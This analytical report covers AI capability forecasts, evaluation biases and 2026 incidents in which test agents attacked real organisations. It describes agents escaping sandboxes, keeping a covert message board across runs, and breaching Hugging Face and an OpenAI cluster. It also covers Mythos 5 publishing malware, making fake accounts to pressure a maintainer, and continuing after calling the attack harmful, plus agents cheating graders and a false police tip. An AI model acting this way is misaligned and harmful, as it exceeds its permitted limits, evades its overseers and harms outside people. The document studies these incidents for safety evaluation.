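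METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and has the same first author as the 2023 replication study. It extended the suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

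### Forecasts against outcomes

A developer who says that a system will stay incapable during its deployment is predicting at least the effects of better scaffolds and further training, and often the abilities of successor models too. Past forecasts show how accurate such claims can be.

Several prominent expectations were too high in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that spring, described very rapid progress towards AI systems that automate AI research. A commenter in tdo's discussion thread compared it with results on the coding test SWE-bench. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the scenario projected 85% by the end of August. The best score in August was about 75%, so models had made roughly half of the expected gain.

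Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, made a similar correction. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Progress had still accelerated, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run.

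A forecast from early 2026 instead underestimated progress. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model. Cotra withdrew the forecast after seven weeks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

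She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She found the individual results more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

Cotra also questioned whether horizons would keep their meaning at such lengths. People routinely split a project of several months into smaller jobs for several colleagues, which they can rarely do with an hour of debugging. If agents could do the same, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour jobs might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this would probably not work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Still, the possibility weakens any argument that a model is safe because its horizon is a tenth of the length of a dangerous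 project.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also set a public goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, states that the company had reached the goal by its own measurements. This is weaker evidence than a forecast scored on a fixed test, because a company that defines a target and measures its own progress has some freedom in deciding when it has succeeded.

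Forecasters of hands-on laboratory work had also overestimated what novices with AI could do. Their errors, and the errors in both directions about software, suggest that a safety argument should not depend on predicting exactly when a bottleneck will disappear. Cotra abandoned even her fairly wide middle range, 15 to 40 hours, before the end of the first quarter.

### Failures that lasted

Some failures persisted through several generations of models. In one of AISI's biological design tasks, the agent must find several pieces of genetic information in online databases and combine them into one design. By 2025, models could find and retrieve the pieces even from general instructions that did not name them. They still struggled to produce the complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. An evaluator who tested only the finished design would have recorded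 little progress, even though retrieval had improved rapidly.

AI research provides a more recent example. In a November follow-up to its September post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. But success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users.

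OpenAI's September claim that its research intern can do tasks of several days and the 46% figure from November can both be true, because the claim is about what the system can do and the figure is about how often it succeeded in practice. Someone deciding whether to delegate work needs the November figure, but an argument that the system is safe because it lacks an ability has to address the September claim, since one success in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

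Judgement seems to be another persistent weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR added such tasks only recently, so its results don't cover enough time to show how long the weakness will last.

Newer models also sometimes lose abilities. AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. Some of this may be noise. If two models each make five attempts at a task, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, the newer one will score lower about 38% of the time. But real losses would not be surprising, since developers change many things between versions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model can do everything its predecessor could. As with scaffolds, a user with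 access to both models can pick whichever handles a given step better.

The strongest criticism of fast trends comes from comparing them with everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from benchmarks with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. For the best model on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Even for matching models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

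One weakness of the comparison is that the 26.7-hour figure was reconstructed from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured on tasks of that length. Naam also discusses the objections that this index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic's models may be further ahead, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

Requiring 80% success also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but their 80% horizon was around 12 minutes. Their success rate must therefore fall only slowly as tasks get longer, and they must fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. In such work, task length is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a task.

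### Fast steps and slow steps

A common explanation for the difference is that developers can train models best on tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. The steps that models mastered quickly fit this explanation, because a program can check whether an agent has found the hidden text in a hacking challenge or whether its software passes the tests.

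Models were slow to master some steps even though they can be checked automatically. A computer can check whether the pieces of a design are in the right order, and inference code either runs correctly or fails. So automatic checking may make rapid progress possible without guaranteeing it. Inference code at a large company has to fit into systems that the model has never seen, whereas most benchmark tasks supply everything the agent needs. Naam similarly argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work.

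Another possible explanation is that models learn single steps quickly but learn to combine them slowly. AISI's trends report supported this in 2025, when it found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber challenges, just as they struggled to complete the biological design. Within months, however, Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step cyber range. Combining steps was only a temporary bottleneck in cyber tasks, so evaluators should not treat it as a lasting limit in biology either.

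It is harder to say how quickly models master steps that depend on the outside world. Slow feedback limits training as well as single attempts. A developer can create thousands of exercises in configuring a server, but simulating months of keeping one running is expensive. That may be one reason models did worse at the later stages of replication tests. Passing an identity check may depend less on the model than on its tools, such as the image generators that AISI expected to help with its simulated check. For steps that need a passport or a physical body, better models may help mainly by recruiting a person to do them.

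Evaluators can use this to judge roughly how long a particular failure will last. A failure is likely to be short-lived if a program can score the step, the agent sometimes completes most of it, and the step requires nothing outside the computer. All three conditions held for the company range in February 2026. There is less evidence that failures last longer when these conditions are missing, because few of the slow steps have been tested repeatedly over a long period.

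### Which failures evaluators test again

The published record may exaggerate how quickly failures disappear, because it overrepresents tasks that are easy to retest, which are also the kind on which models improve fastest. Evaluators can build a cyber range or a coding test and run it on every new model for little money, but repeating a laboratory trial or a months-long test of keeping servers running is much harder.

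Publication adds to the effect, because AISI and news outlets report it when a model solves the hardest range, but nobody has a reason to write about a step that every model still fails. Charts can also hide setbacks. The lines in AISI's trends report follow the best result so far, so they can never go down, even if newer models do worse on a fifth of the tasks. The best result so far is the right measure of what somebody can do with the available models, but a poor measure of how a new model compares with the last one.

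Other evaluation practices make progress look slower. Evaluators replace tests that models have solved with harder ones, so the remaining failures are on difficult tasks. A fixed token cap hides more of newer models' ability than of older models', and once a model has solved nearly every task in a test, further gains no longer show in its score. In January, METR noted that even its new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. These effects do not reliably cancel out, and nobody can calculate the overall bias from published results alone.

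Averaging only the steps that later models have mastered underestimates how long failures last. Medical researchers would make a similar mistake if they averaged only the survival times of patients who died during a study and left out those still alive at the end, which would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Suppose an evaluator records 20 failed steps. Later models master eight of them within a year, after four months on average, and the other twelve are still unsolved two years later. The average for the eight is four months, but 60% of all the failures have lasted more than two years. A developer would still be unwise to rely on any one failure lasting, because 40% of them disappeared within a year.

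To make this calculation for AI agents, evaluators would have to list the failed steps in advance, test each new model on all of them, and report which ones it still fails. METR's long software tasks come close to such a list. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks at least occasionally, and the record also includes the five it never solved.

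## What happened when agents reached real systems

A retest shows whether an agent still fails a step in the test, but the safety argument is about real banks, companies and websites. Real systems can be harder than tests. AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could finish a range using methods that a watchful company would have noticed and blocked. Real systems can also be easier, because simulated services break and agents in tests often lack accounts that an ordinary user would have. At ARC Evals, an overseer ended one browsing session when the agent met a CAPTCHA, so the log doesn't show how far the agent would have got.

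In several accidents in 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations. The evaluators published accounts of the attacks, which make it possible to compare what the agents got past with what stopped them.

### A sign-up that needed a phone number

One of these runs closely resembles the stalled sign-ups of 2023. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. Both companies believed the models had no internet access, and the prompts said so, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

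In one challenge, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package in a public registry. It needed an email address to open a registry account, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It found no free phone service and failed several times to get money for a paid one. It then went back to looking for an email provider, found a free one that the registry had not blocked, and opened the registry account.

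An evaluator who had tested the two hard steps separately would have correctly recorded that the agent could not get a phone number or money. It would still have been wrong to conclude that the agent could not publish the package, because another route avoided both steps. How close the agent came to paying also matters, since a record of failure alone does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed how close the agent came to paying among the questions the company had not fully answered.

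The registry's automated security removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed it. One was a security firm's malware scanner, which ran the package to inspect it. The agent collected login details from the scanner and used them to get into the firm's database.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the three it had disclosed in July. In the three that did not involve Mythos 5, the agents turned to real targets after something in the test had gone wrong:

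- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target in four runs and attacked a real company with the same name.
- An internal research model could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

An agent's failures normally deserve less weight when the test is broken. In these runs, a broken test also led agents to do something more dangerous than the task they were failing.

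The attacks Anthropic described in July needed no advanced skill, since weak passwords and unprotected pages were enough. They began in April, and when Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. A range without active defenders may be fairly realistic for targets like these.

Only the research model stopped because it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic at first presented this as an encouraging sign. When it later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. Evaluators have to test a model's own restraint repeatedly, as they would any other barrier.

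Irregular's tests also affected a second developer. According to OpenAI, Irregular reported on 29 July that a misconfiguration had given OpenAI's models internet access, and in one test the fictional target's name again matched a real domain.

### Agents that kept each other's progress

OpenAI's own incident, which it disclosed on 21 July, involved a more serious breach of isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that for many tasks had no internet access. Most agents were also supposed to work alone. The sandboxes could reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had tested and validated this arrangement, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used them to reach the internet. They also used the store to leave notes for one another.

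The first note dates from 12 May. By 4 July, the agents had made so many requests that the store stopped working. OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished this work, agents found new ways onto the internet and started another board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

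Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models and disclosed it on 16 July, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

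The message board let agents keep their progress across separate runs. One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them, and a later agent used them to run its own code on the company's servers. This undermines an assumption behind the statistics of repeated attempts, that each failure erases the agent's progress. An evaluator who starts every run from a clean sandbox might expect that to be true. When progress carries over, the same record of failures justifies expecting failure over far fewer further attempts.

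The incident also shows that a failed test may reveal little about how dangerous an agent is. The agents were working on ExploitGym, where each task requires exploiting a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Someone making an inability argument could have cited these failures, yet agents stuck on such tasks broke into a company.

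The agents' scores did not reveal the intrusion either. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct text by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board.

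### The maintainer who said no

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had judged the risk of this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

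In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake accounts on a real platform, the kind of step that had stopped agents in 2023, and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow. One refusal is also weak evidence of safety, since the maintainer of another project might be less careful.

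Unlike most incidents, this one has a known total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run out of 35. The interval is probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The figures measure how often agents tried something unsanctioned, not how often they would have succeeded.

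Difficulty again contributed to agents going out of bounds. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the task appeared to have no legitimate solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

### Minor actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in the tool they used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

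The barriers in these cases were mostly ordinary restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete the task as given. Persistence is also useful at a bottleneck step, so an evaluator who scores only the prescribed route may miss what the agent does after that route fails.

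Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model filled in a police form with an invented sighting connected to an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the model had still submitted false information to the police. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

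Bot Mutiny also reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google said the model stopped each time. The company did not disclose the incident until a newspaper approached it. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test.

### What one success can prove

An incident proves that an agent could pass a barrier at least once, under the conditions of that run. This refutes a claim that agents cannot pass it, but does not give a success rate. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them a model attacked real organisations. Dividing six by 141,006 would not give a success rate either, because the review included every run in which a model might have obtained internet access, and most cybersecurity tests had no connection to find. The count of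 incidents may also be incomplete. The first search missed a group of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Published incidents also overrepresent success. An agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed at the first barrier would be much less likely to appear in a report than one that broke into a company.

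None of these agents completed a catastrophic task. Anthropic found that none of the models in its July report had copied itself out of its test environment. OpenAI's agents gained extensive access to two companies' systems but used it largely to look for answers to a test. Mythos 5's run is evidence that opening an account had become possible, but it never got the money it was looking for, so paying for something remained a bottleneck, at least in that run. An agent trying to replicate would have to pay for servers or take them over and then keep control of them for months, whereas the longest of Anthropic's runs lasted about 34 hours.

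The models also ran without the safeguards that the public versions have. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore better evidence of the models' capabilities than of how they will behave for ordinary users.

Evaluators have rebuilt the incidents in simulation to estimate how often models act this way. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed AISI's run from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a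 real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

With enough edits, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person, but then resumed the task and carried out the attack. Six of the seven tested models often showed the same inconsistency. Evaluators therefore cannot treat a model's stated objection to a step as evidence that it will stop there.

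Nothing in these reconstructions is real and models may notice, which is the weakness the reconstructions were meant to overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated while it was attacking them.

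### Attacks directed by people

The accidents involved no human attacker, so they don't establish whether criminals can use the abilities that agents show in tests. Field evidence on this is growing. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance.

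On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Attackers who bought access from resellers did not need to get their own account with the developer, a step that could otherwise have stopped them.

The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So some of what agents do in tests, particularly their speed and persistence, has also appeared in real attacks. Their ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face, is much less evident in those attacks.

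This gap could mean real defences are harder to beat than tests suggest, but it has other possible explanations. Many attackers rely on open models, which trail the best closed ones by months, and they have little reason to use an unknown flaw when a weak password is enough. Investigators also see only the attacks that somebody notices, and two of the organisations Claude broke into learned of the breach from Anthropic.
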